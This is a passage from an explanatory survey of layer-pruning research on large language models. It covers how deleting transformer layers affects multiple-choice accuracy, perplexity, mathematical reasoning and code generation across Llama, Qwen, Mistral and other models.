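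Gromov and colleagues infer that healing, the extra training after deletion, repairs the join between the layers on either side of the gap and does not supply new knowledge. In a test on Llama-2-70B, they deleted the deepest layers except the last, without using the angles to choose them. Accuracy on MMLU fell rapidly towards chance, but after healing this model did nearly as well as one whose block they had chosen by angle. Healing used only 328 million tokens, about one six-thousandth of Llama 2's original training data, which also supports their inference.

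After Shi and colleagues removed 31% of the layers of Llama3-8B and fine-tuned it on test-like questions, it scored 95% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. Without fine-tuning, the same model had scored at most 72% with just one middle layer removed, so the fine-tuning had probably taught it the task.

### Where accuracy collapsed

As Gromov and colleagues deleted more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed close to its original level and then dropped to chance. The collapse came at these points:

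| Models | Layers in the full model | Share deleted when MMLU falls to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | about 25% |
| Qwen-7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | about 20% |

Healing moved the collapse only slightly. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gave similar curves, although healing mattered more there.

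Gromov and colleagues suggested that either training fails to make good use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge that such questions need. They did not claim that the deep layers were useless, since scores in grade-school mathematics fell as soon as layers were deleted. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) also reports that removing even one layer can sharply reduce performance in mathematics and code.

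The second group scored layers one at a time. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, defined the Block Influence of a layer as

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos( x(l), x(l+1) )

where the average runs over all tokens in a sample of books. A layer that leaves the direction of every vector unchanged scores 0. They deleted the layers with the lowest scores, which did not have to be neighbours, and in their main tests they did no healing. After losing nine of its 32 layers, Llama2-7B scored 44.0% on MMLU, against 45.4% for the full model. Baichuan2-7B, a mainly Chinese model, lost a similar share and fell further, from 53.9% to 45.8%.

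A low Block Influence doesn't necessarily mean that a layer is redundant, because the residual stream grows as layers add to it. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there. After L additions the stream has length √L, and its cosine similarity to the stream after the next addition is √(L/(L+1)). The second addition then has a Block Influence of 0.29 and the 31st only 0.016, although both layers add equally much. Men and colleagues derive the same growth for an untrained transformer and use it to explain why deep layers might matter little. In trained models, removing a single layer generally did less harm if its score was low, so the score helps to predict the damage from a deletion, although it doesn't measure how much a layer contributes.

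### What a flat accuracy curve can hide

Men and colleagues also removed layers from a reduced-precision copy of Llama2-7B and measured its perplexity and MMLU score. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so a perplexity of 8 means the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of one in eight.

| Layers kept | Perplexity | Loss in nats | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.0 | 2.08 | 43.2% |
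| 29 | 9.4 | 2.25 | 42.3% |
| 27 | 11.4 | 2.44 | 43.2% |
| 23 | 40.8 | 3.71 | 43.4% |

With nine layers deleted and 23 left, the model's MMLU score was no lower than at the start, but the model gave the actual next token a typical probability of one in 41. The MMLU score alone would not have shown that deleting those layers affected next-token prediction.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, dropped layers from Llama2-13B using the method of Gromov and colleagues and counted how many MMLU answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy barely changed, but the number of flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers dropped. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

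It is surprising that the flips cancel out, because a right answer can change to any of three wrong options, while a wrong answer can change to only one right option. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the model's lower confidence when it is wrong. In the chat version of Llama2-13B, the top option's probability exceeded the second option's by 0.72 when the model was right and by 0.44 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers. They tested this explanation on models with compressed weights, not on models with layers removed, but it should apply to any mild damage.

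Flips don't prove that the model has lost knowledge. If the right option was only slightly ahead, the model may have been guessing, and losing that point matters little. But the steady rise in flips indicates that even the layers deleted before the critical point had been influencing answers, which the benchmark average didn't show.

### Smooth loss and abrupt accuracy

Gromov and colleagues found that the healed models' next-token loss on web text rose slowly and linearly as more layers were removed, even through the points where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama-2-70B, the rise stayed slow up to at least 80% deletion, which leaves 16 of 80 layers. They leave open the question of why healing removes the abrupt change in loss but not the one in accuracy.

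Before healing, the loss also jumped, at roughly the same fractions of layers removed as accuracy did. So the whole explanation can't be that loss is continuous while accuracy has a threshold.

Healing probably accounts for much of the contrast. It trained the models to predict web text, which is what the loss measures, and very little of that loss depends on choosing a letter after an exam question. A model with 16 layers left can recover grammar, common phrases and the general topic of a page without regaining the ability to choose between four answers. The smooth loss curve therefore isn't evidence that question answering also declined smoothly. Testing that would require a continuous score on the exam questions themselves, such as the probability the model assigns to the right letter.

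A threshold also doesn't explain why accuracy on a whole benchmark would collapse at once, because different questions could fail after different numbers of deletions. If the failures were spread evenly from the 10th deletion to the 40th, accuracy would fall in a straight line over those 30 deletions. For accuracy to fall to chance within three or four deletions, most of the questions must fail within that short range, so something must link failures on subjects as different as contract law and organic chemistry.

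The method itself might cause some of the jumps. The best block of 30 layers need not contain the best block of 29, so neighbouring points on a curve can represent quite different models. But the simpler recipe for Llama-2-70B always extends the same block downwards, and the healed model still collapses abruptly.

Another possibility is that a deletion breaks a step common to all MMLU questions, in which the model turns a judgement about content into one of the letters A to D. The model would then fail on all subjects together, even though many of the relevant facts might remain in its weights. It might, for instance, start giving the same letter every time.

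### A transition between silent and decisive layers

Shi and colleagues looked for this kind of shared failure by tracking the decision margin at each layer, which is the correct option's average logit lead over the highest-scoring wrong option. They also tracked option frequency, the share of questions for which a given option has the highest logit. If a layer ranks A first on every question, the frequency of A is 100%.

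Shi and colleagues found zero crossings at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B. They call the layers before the crossing the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. In Llama3-8B, the early preference for one option lasted until about layer 13, and the predictions then became more varied.

They then deleted layers greedily. At each step they computed the Block Influence of every remaining layer, removed the one with the lowest score and measured again. If accuracy dropped too far in one step, they restarted from a different set of deletions. The procedure mostly removed late layers first, and the margin still became positive before the end of the network. Once it had also removed enough earlier layers, the margin stayed negative to the last layer and accuracy collapsed. They conclude that a collapsed model no longer has enough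 depth to reach the transition.

To support this, they report a correlation of −0.96 between the layer where the crossing occurs and the share of layers a model could lose before collapse, but the data come from only three models. The two Llama models cross at layers 18 and 19 and can lose many layers, while Qwen3-4B crosses at layer 30 and can lose few. The correlation therefore mostly compares Qwen3-4B with the Llama models, and any other difference between them could produce it. Testing each model on several tasks adds points to the graph but no independent models.

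One of their own deletions also conflicts with the claim that removing silent layers causes immediate collapse. The fourth layer they removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, near the bottom, and the model did not collapse, so some early layers are evidently dispensable.

Removing individual layers near the crossing gives better evidence, because the final scores do not depend on reading intermediate layers. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

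| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MMLU | PIQA (everyday physics) | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 64% | 80% | 78% |
| 17 | 72% | 57% | 81% | 81% |
| 18 | 82% | 61% | 81% | 79% |
| 19 | 83% | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| 17 and 18 | 55% | 41% | 77% | 78% |
| 18 and 19 | 66% | 54% | 79% | 78% |

Layer 17 clearly matters more than its neighbours for the ARC science questions and MMLU. It makes almost no difference on PIQA and BoolQ, although the model scores far above chance on both. This suggests that layer 17 has a narrower role than making decisions in general. MMLU and nearly all the ARC questions offer four options, while PIQA and BoolQ offer two, so the layer might help match an answer to one of several labels. The experiment doesn't isolate that step.

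A comparison of whole representations gives a similar hint. Shi and colleagues deleted half the layers of Llama3-8B and compared the last of the remaining 16 with every layer of the full model. Its vectors most resembled those of layer 24 when averaged over the text, but those of layer 9 at the position where the model had to answer. The shortened model may still carry much of what the deep layers normally contain but fail to use it to answer, although similar vectors don't prove that the knowledge is usable.

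### Why the zero crossing is a poor marker

Calling the early layers silent assumes that a negative margin means no useful information. With four options, that is a mistake. Suppose the four logits are independent random draws from the same normal distribution. The correct option has the top score a quarter of the time, but the margin compares it with the best of three rivals, and the best of three random draws tends to be high. The average margin is therefore −0.85 standard deviations. Giving the correct option a fixed advantage changes the figures as follows:

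| Advantage of the correct option | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 25% |
| 0.40 | −0.45 | 36% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.50 | +0.65 | 70% |

Advantages and margins are in standard deviations. Accuracy has doubled from 25% to 50% by the time the average margin reaches zero, so the information that raised accuracy must have entered at earlier layers, where the margin was still negative.

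A fixed preference for one option makes the margin even harder to interpret. Suppose a layer always puts A ahead of the other three by an amount g. The margin is +g on the quarter of questions where A is correct and −g on the rest, which averages −g/2. If the next layers only remove this preference, the margin rises towards zero without any gain in information about the questions. This could account for part of the steep rise in Llama3-8B, where a single option dominates the early layers. Subtracting each option's average logit before computing the margin would separate the removal of a fixed preference from a gain in information.

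Shi and colleagues also added random noise at different depths and found the silent layers far more fragile. This too would happen even without a phase change, because noise added early passes through more layers and can grow on the way.

The rise is still steep. The readable answer seems to change a great deal over a few layers in these three models, and removing layers 17 and 18 does unusual damage. But the evidence doesn't establish that the layers below some boundary contain no information about the answer.

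### Testing every choice of layers

All the curves so far depend on a rule for choosing which layers to delete, and a poor rule would make a model look more fragile than it is. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (October 2026), Su, Xiang and colleagues measured how good such rules are by trying every possible choice. There are about 226 million ways to remove 12 single layers from a 32-layer model, so they mostly removed layers in pairs, which reduces the number to 8,008. They evaluated about 53,000 shortened versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, with and without repair.

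Their repair is a form of healing that needs no further training. It replaces each run of deleted layers with a linear map T, which acts on the MLP output m of the last layer before the gap. If y is the rest of the residual stream at that point and h is the vector that the deleted layers would have passed on, the method chooses T so that

y + m · T ≈ h

as closely as possible in the least-squares sense, with a small penalty on large entries in T. In most models the map can then be merged into an existing weight matrix.

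Without repair, deleting one long block was usually a bad idea. Su and colleagues define the cost c of a deletion as the increase in next-token loss. For two pairs of layers, i and j, the interaction is

c(i and j) − c(i) − c(j)

This value was positive for neighbouring layers and fell to almost zero for layers about ten apart, except for a few essential pairs, most of them at the bottom of the model. Removing two neighbours therefore did more damage than removing each separately would suggest. For deletions of eight or more layers, the best choice always consisted of two or three separate runs, and deleting the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

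With repair, the best choice of layers to remove became a single block, or a block and one other run. One linear map can replace a whole run of layers, including much of the interaction among them, whereas maps for separate runs are fitted independently and can interfere with one another. For Llama-3.1-8B with 12 layers removed, the best unrepaired model had a perplexity of 84, compared with 14 for the full model. Repairing that model lowered its perplexity to 44, and the best choice under repair reached 35. Which layers a model can spare therefore depends on what the experimenter does to the remaining layers afterwards, even for one model and one text.

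This makes the 2024 results look better in one respect, because deleting a single block is a disadvantage without healing but close to ideal with a linear repair. The comparison is only suggestive, though, since Gromov and colleagues healed their models with further training, which Su and colleagues did not test in their exhaustive search.

Which layers are deleted also depends on the score used to choose them. Su and colleagues ran a greedy search that removed one layer at a time, applied the repair and kept whichever deletion gave the best result. One version minimized the loss on Wikipedia text, while another maximized the probability of the correct answer letter on 285 MMLU questions not in the final test. The table compares both versions with deletion by Block Influence. All the models received the same kind of linear repair, and the last three columns give MMLU accuracy.

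| Model and its full MMLU score | Layers removed | Block Influence | Search on Wikipedia loss | Search on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (68%) | 8 of 32 | 67% | 27% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (68%) | 12 of 32 | 58% | 24% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B (81%) | 10 of 40 | 68% | 25% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B (81%) | 15 of 40 | 25% | 24% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-4B (61%) | 8 of 34 | 24% | 25% | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (64%) | 7 of 28 | 36% | 25% | 31% |

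Gemma-3-4B collapses after losing eight layers chosen by Block Influence, but keeps most of its score after losing eight others. The collapse point therefore depends on the deletion rule as well as the model. The fractions that Gromov and colleagues reported are minimums, and a better choice of layers might allow more deletions. Their ranking of model families could also change, since Qwen3-14B scores either 25% or 53% after 15 deletions, depending on which layers are removed.

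A deletion that is better for loss can be worse for question answering. When eight layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, choosing them by a search on Wikipedia loss gave a perplexity of 23 but near-chance accuracy on MMLU. Choosing them by Block Influence gave a worse perplexity, 39, but kept almost the full MMLU score. The Wikipedia search removed middle layers, which contribute little to predicting ordinary text but are necessary for MMLU. The search on MMLU removed deep layers instead. In these newer models, as in the older ones, many deep layers are unnecessary for multiple-choice questions, provided that enough of the middle remains.

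The models that scored at chance failed in two ways, which accuracy alone does not distinguish. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B had a quarter of their layers removed, chosen by Wikipedia loss, they still put between 80% and 93% of the probability on the letters A to D, and neither gave the same letter for more than 56% of the questions. These models followed the format but usually picked the wrong letter. When Qwen3-14B instead had a block of ten layers removed, chosen by cosine similarity, it put only 6% of the probability on the four letters, and A was its top choice for 80% of the questions. Neither result shows whether the model has lost the facts or can no longer use them to pick an answer.

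The exact optima are for perplexity on short English passages, with at most 12 layers deleted. The MMLU figures come from the greedy search, so better choices of layers to delete may exist.

### Why deletion and early exit disagree

Llama2-7B can lose nine of its 32 layers with hardly any change in its MMLU score. But in the oracle test by Wei and colleagues, it could skip only about 1.5 layers per token on the same benchmark. These results can both be right because the two experiments remove different layers and use different standards.

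An early exit drops the last layer, which the angular-distance rule usually keeps. Men and colleagues measured what the last layer of Llama2-7B contributes by removing parts of it:

| Part removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention of the last layer | 7.65 |
| MLP of the last layer | 12.35 |
| The whole last layer | 13.37 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP is in effect part of the readout, because it puts the vector into the form that the output matrix requires. An early exit removes this MLP along with the layers the experimenter wants to test.

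The oracle test is also stricter. It compares all the logits, whereas a deletion study checks only which of four letters scores highest, and changed answers don't affect the result if they offset each other. The 23-layer version of Llama2-7B has five times the perplexity of the full model, so it would probably fail the oracle test.

Healing accounts for a further part of the gap. The simple recipe for Llama-2-70B keeps the last layer but removes the layers just before it. Without healing, accuracy soon falls to near chance, much as expected from an early exit. With healing, the model keeps most of its MMLU score until about half its layers are removed. Assuming that so little training on web text did not teach the model the answers, the vectors at mid-depth must already contain most of what it needs for these questions. The unhealed model lacks a way to turn those vectors into an answer letter.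 Because healing adjusts the MLPs throughout the remaining network, the experiment does not show how much of this repair happens in the last layer.

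## Which tasks fail first when layers are removed

The deletion experiments described so far mostly scored multiple-choice answers. When a shortened model has to write out its answer, performance usually drops first on mathematics and code, sometimes after the loss of a single layer. Tests of knowledge and reasoning often differ in format as well as in subject. Knowledge tests tend to supply the right answer as an option, while reasoning tests tend to require hundreds of tokens of correct working. This difference complicates the popular explanation that early layers hold the facts and later layers reason with them.

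### Removing one layer at a time

On MMLU, Song and colleagues changed only the scoring method, and different layers looked important. Their other single-layer experiments are harder to interpret, because the task changed along with the scoring method:

| Task | Scored by | Model | Layers that mattered most | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a scene (HellaSwag) | Probabilities | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Early | 30 or 50 points, depending on the score |
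| Looking up the value for a key | Probabilities | LLaMA-3.1-8B | First few | 80 points |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MathQA) | Probabilities | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Early and middle | 6 or 8 points, depending on the score |
| Written mathematics (GSM8K) | Generated answer | Qwen3-8B | 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 points |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. Yet accuracy fell very little on MathQA, which they scored by probability. Its questions are hard to answer without written working, so the full model may already have scored poorly. The steep losses on GSM8K could come from the mathematics, the written format or both.

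The sensitive layers for GSM8K are not all deep, either. Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is in the first fifth of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered here from 0. Removing any one of certain attention heads from the last layer, layer 35, lowered the score by about 60 points. Song and colleagues call these reasoning heads. But the last layer also helps prepare the vector for the readout, so its heads might be necessary for any written answer. Removing the same heads while the model writes ordinary prose would test this. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, written mathematics depended most on shallow and middle layers.

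The layers needed for retrieval vary between models too. LLaMA-3.1-8B could look up a value as long as its first few layers were intact, while the older LLaMA-1 7B also lost accuracy without layer 8 or 10. In another test, giving LLaMA-3.1-8B supporting text for science questions made it more robust to the loss of almost any layer, especially the middle and deep ones, so information in the prompt can partly replace what those layers contribute.

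### Long mathematical reasoning

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two recent models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Their hardest test was AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. As they deleted the layers of Qwen3-8B with the lowest Block Influence, its MMLU score declined slowly, but its AIME24 score dropped sharply after the first deletion and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

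They then gave the shortened models more computation. In one experiment, they raised the limit on thinking from 512 to 8,192 tokens. They shortened the models in three ways: by Block Influence, by deleting the deepest layers except the last, and by merging similar layers. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, averaged over the three methods:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
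|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 32% | 11% |
| 2,048 | 36% | 11% |
| 4,096 | 37% | 12% |
| 8,192 | 45% | 15% |

With one layer removed, the model still solved about a third of the problems or more and gained from longer reasoning, so "collapse" describes the loss of two layers better than the loss of one. The other model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. Losing one layer substantially reduced its gain from longer reasoning, and after losing two, its accuracy stayed flat or fell as it was allowed to reason for longer.

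In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any was correct. Qwen3-8B improved, but after two or more deletions it still scored far below the intact model. Lucky guesses can't have helped much, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Wang and colleagues tried to heal the shortened models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions, updating either all the weights or only small added matrices. This did not close the gap with the intact model. Updating all the weights on 10,000 solutions worked best, and it helped most in models missing two or three layers, but even then the intact model's lead grew as the thinking limit rose. Wang and colleagues leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would restore the ability.

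The shortened models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an output as a loop if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. In Qwen3-8B, deleting one layer chosen by Block Influence raised the share of outputs that looped from 10% to 40%, and deleting two raised it to 100%. Looping can't fully explain the models' failures, because fine-tuning almost eliminated it without restoring accuracy. Merging one layer into its neighbour instead of deleting it left only 3% of outputs looping, fewer than in the intact model. Yet after light fine-tuning, this merged model solved at most 27% of the AIME24 problems.

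With one layer removed and a limit of 8,192 tokens, a mild penalty on frequent tokens, meant to discourage repetition, cut accuracy from 43% to 16%. This is weak evidence about the shortened model in particular, because mathematical writing has to repeat its symbols, so the penalty might hurt an intact model as well.

Fine-tuning also restored some outward signs of careful reasoning. An automated judge counted how often s1.1-7B checked its results on AIME24. The average was 2.2 checks before deletion, 0.9 after removing one layer chosen by Block Influence, and 2.3 after full fine-tuning. However, the model did not regain its lost accuracy.

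### What healing restores

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, the healing data come from the model itself. The intact model writes a response to each training prompt, and the shortened model learns to reproduce it. The researchers removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, healed them and tested them on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and four writing tasks. The writing tasks were GSM8K, two sets of programming problems and a summarization test. These are average scores as a share of the intact model's, for deletion by Block Influence:

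| Model | Multiple choice | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 86% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 42% |

These percentages exaggerate the gap, because guessing earns points only on the multiple-choice tests. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, the shortened Llama scored 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. This still counts as keeping 77% of the original performance, because the intact model scored only 34%. If we subtract the guessing rate from every score first, the average share of performance that Llama kept on the multiple-choice tests drops from 90% to about 76%, the same as on GSM8K. Qwen's drops from 80% to about 64%, still well above the 33% it kept on GSM8K.

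The researchers also trained three shortened models specifically for the test, updating all their weights on nearly 54,000 solutions that the intact models wrote to GSM8K training problems. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

With the same number of layers removed, Llama and Mistral had both scored higher on GSM8K after cheaper training on general instructions (60% and 18%) than after the specialized training, so the specialized results are not an upper limit on recovery. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, later brought a version of Mistral with seven layers removed to 28.5%, although its score fell sharply when training continued too long. The gap is hard to close, but we can't tell from these experiments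 how far better training could narrow it.

Other writing tasks can fail before mathematics does. When the researchers removed two layers from the end of Llama and healed it, the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its summarization score. When they chose the two layers by Block Influence instead, it kept 93% of its GSM8K score and 98% of its summarization score. How robust a task looks can therefore depend on which layers are removed.

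Reasoning models have shown similar losses after more extensive healing. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compares shortened versions of a 12-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Mamba layers. After training on 6 billion tokens, the 56-layer version averaged 51.5% on reasoning benchmarks, the 54-layer version 47.4%, and the 52-layer version 44.9%.

### A model with half its layers

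Much longer training can restore a good deal more. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) made two smaller versions of Llama 3.1 8B, called Minitron models. They deleted 16 of the 32 layers in one, and kept all 32 in the other but made each layer narrower. Both have 4.5 billion parameters and were trained on 94 billion tokens to imitate the full model's predictions. Because they are the same size, comparing them is a fairer test of depth than comparing a shortened model with a much larger original.

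| Test | Full model | 16 layers | 32 narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 42.3% | 30.7% | 32.4% |
| GSM8K | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |
| GSM8K after instruction tuning | 83.8% | 71.1% | 79.8% |

Before instruction tuning, the two small models differ by only about two points on MMLU and on the Python problems in MBPP, but by 24 points on GSM8K. The loss of depth evidently hurt grade-school mathematics much more than the other two tests. The small difference on MBPP counts against any claim that all written reasoning needs the missing layers.

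The last row shows that grade-school mathematics doesn't require 32 layers, even though freshly shortened models score poorly on it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports that the 16-layer model reached only 23.9% on GSM8K after further fine-tuning, about half the original model's score. Sreenivas and colleagues had reached 71.1% by training it on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and then on preferences between answers. Such extensive training may have taught the model much of this mathematics anew, so the result doesn't prove that the ability had survived the deletion.

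### Knowledge and reasoning in the same format

In a fair comparison of knowledge and reasoning, the model should write its answer in both cases. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) does this for versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing one layer at a time. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were between 10% and 30%. On mathematics, removing the most important layers lowered performance by 60% to 80%. This is the best evidence here that mathematics depends more on particular layers than factual recall does. But the answers still differ in length, since a trivia answer is usually a few words and a worked solution may need a hundred or more.

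Removing more of the model makes factual answers fail too. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed either the attention parts or the MLPs of eight layers of Mistral-7B, without healing:

| Test | Full model | Eight attention parts removed | Eight MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 27.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
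| GSM8K (worked solutions) | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0% |

Without the eight attention parts, the model lost a quarter of its score on both written tests and almost nothing on MMLU. Without the eight MLPs, it could barely answer factual questions in its own words, although its MMLU score fell by only three points. If the remaining layers had kept the knowledge intact, the NQ-Open score should have fallen much less. MMLU and NQ-Open contain different questions, so this comparison can't completely isolate the effect of answer format.

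Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked the same questions with and without answer options. They set half the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero but kept all its layers, so their results apply only indirectly to depth. Of the English questions that the intact model answered correctly both ways, the damaged model answered 12% correctly only when it saw the options. The share was 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Across all the languages, the first token of the correct answer to these questions typically ranked third or fourth. In ordinary generation the model picks the top token, so even a small drop in rank can make it miss the answer.

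In one example, the intact model said the Azores were discovered "Around 1427", and the damaged one said "the 15th century". The scoring was strict enough to count the second answer as a failure, although it was compatible with the first and only less precise. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the accuracy gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge was probably a loss of the expected answer style.

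Mathematics seems more sensitive than knowledge to the loss of single layers, but knowledge looks more robust on multiple-choice tests than when the model has to write the answer. These results therefore don't support a simple split between knowledge in shallow layers and reasoning in deep ones.

### Small errors over long answers

A rival explanation needs no special reasoning layers: small errors accumulate, as in the earlier estimate for a 100-token solution. If each token is acceptable with probability p, and errors are independent and fatal, an answer of n tokens succeeds with probability

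P = p^n

| Reliability per token | 1 token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |

If removing a layer lowered the chance of getting each token right from 0.999 to 0.99, accuracy on a test that depends on one token would hardly change, but success on a 1,000-token solution that needs every token right would fall from 37% to about 0.004%. Such errors would roughly explain the order of failure in Qwen3-8B, where AIME24, which needs thousands of tokens of reasoning, fails before MMLU, which needs one choice.

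He and colleagues found direct evidence that damage grows as a shortened model generates text. They removed the attention parts of eight layers from Qwen2.5-7B and compared its predictions with the intact model's on a GSM8K problem. The predictions were much closer at the first generated token than at later ones. Both models predict the first token from the same text, but each then continues from its own output, so a different word early on gives them different contexts.

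They also derived an approximation for how far a small disturbance moves the predictions. If a deletion changes the logit of each token by Δz, then at the usual sampling temperature of 1

KL ≈ ½ · Var(Δz)

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Raising every logit by the same amount has no effect, while uneven changes among the likely tokens matter a great deal. Multiple-choice scores, which compare only the options, can miss most of those changes.

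The two assumptions behind p^n are too strong, however. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and object that most tokens are easy to predict from their context. In their alternative, k important tokens have a high error rate and the remaining n − k a very low one:

P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If a 1,000-token solution has 20 important tokens that are each correct 98% of the time, and the others never fail, it succeeds 67% of the time. If those 20 tokens are each correct only 90% of the time, it succeeds 12% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this model of errors from other studies and did not measure both error rates on one benchmark, but it is still a more plausible account of how a mostly fluent solution can go wrong.

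One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave intact models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 steps without a mistake. Putting wrong totals into the earlier conversation reduced later accuracy further, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect.

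Recovery may also explain why Qwen3-8B, after losing one layer, did better with a higher thinking limit. If each extra token only added another chance of failure, longer reasoning would have helped only if the model needed the space to finish.

### Arithmetic in a single token

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested arithmetic without requiring a long answer. It used prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer, which had to be a digit from 0 to 9. The paper removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and ran 200 of these problems on each version. Removing layers near the middle substantially lowered both accuracy and the probability of the correct digit. Removing a quarter of the layers from three models lowered their average accuracy to 29%. Healing recovered part of the loss, and Llama ended at about 50%, compared with 60% when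 intact.

Accumulated errors cannot explain this result, because the model has not yet generated any text that could contain a mistake, and the intact and shortened models read the same prompt. In the formula above, n is 1, so P equals p. Removing layers must therefore have damaged the computation of that one token. Errors can still accumulate over later tokens. If a solution needs five calculations and the reliability of each falls from 99% to 80%, the chance of getting all five right falls from 95% to 33%.

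*All for One* (2025), a study of intact Llama-3-8B, suggests why the middle layers matter. It reports that attention in layers 15 and 16 carries the numbers in a problem to the last token, where the model computes the answer. The model kept 95% of its accuracy without nearly 60 of the 64 attention heads in these layers, so only a few of them are important. Deleting one of these layers would therefore cut off part of the input to the calculation. The layers that do the calculating might be undamaged but no longer receive the numbers, so a failure at arithmetic would not show that arithmetic is stored in the deleted layer.

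The 16-layer Minitron did especially badly on this test. It scored 13%, close to the 10% expected from choosing digits at random, while the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 58%. Training on nearly 100 billion tokens and further fine-tuning did not restore the ability. The result is compatible with the 71.1% that a different, instruction-tuned version scored on GSM8K, because that version could write out its working, while the single-token test requires two operations at once without notes. The test is also hard for intact models, so it can't measure everything that a written solution needs.

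Ordinary solutions do contain simple arithmetic errors, though. In one problem about chickens, a shortened model correctly worked out that there were 32 birds laying six eggs a day each, but gave the product as 364 instead of 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 to get the weekly total and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548. The text remained fluent, as it often did in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama when removing a layer sharply lowered their scores. Incoherent or repetitive writing therefore doesn't fully explain the failures in mathematics.

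Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B had a similarly specific effect on code, sharply increasing the number of programs with unbalanced brackets. In one example, a shortened model had to write a program to count how many elements of a list must change for the list to read the same in both directions. It wrote a suitable loop but closed a square bracket with a round one, so the program could not run. The method was right, and replacing that one character would make the program correct, but the single wrong token was enough to fail the task.

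Bracket errors persisted after healing, along with undefined variables and other faults. They were more common when the model had to write a program from a description alone than when the prompt supplied the first line. But fixing the syntax would not have corrected every answer. The healed Qwen2.5-7B wrote valid code more often than the other models on the task that supplied the first line, yet far fewer of its programs gave the right results.

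## Skipping single layers and measuring how layers depend on each other

Removing most single layers hardly changes how well a model predicts ordinary text, but removing one layer can ruin its arithmetic. These results don't directly show what the removed layer does, because removing it also changes the input to every layer above it. Several groups have therefore measured how much one layer's output changes when another layer is missing. They found that layers in the second half of many models depend little on one another, although the model still needs them to predict the current token. They also found that removing several layers together can do far more or far less damage than removing each one separately would suggest.

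### Deleting and swapping layers

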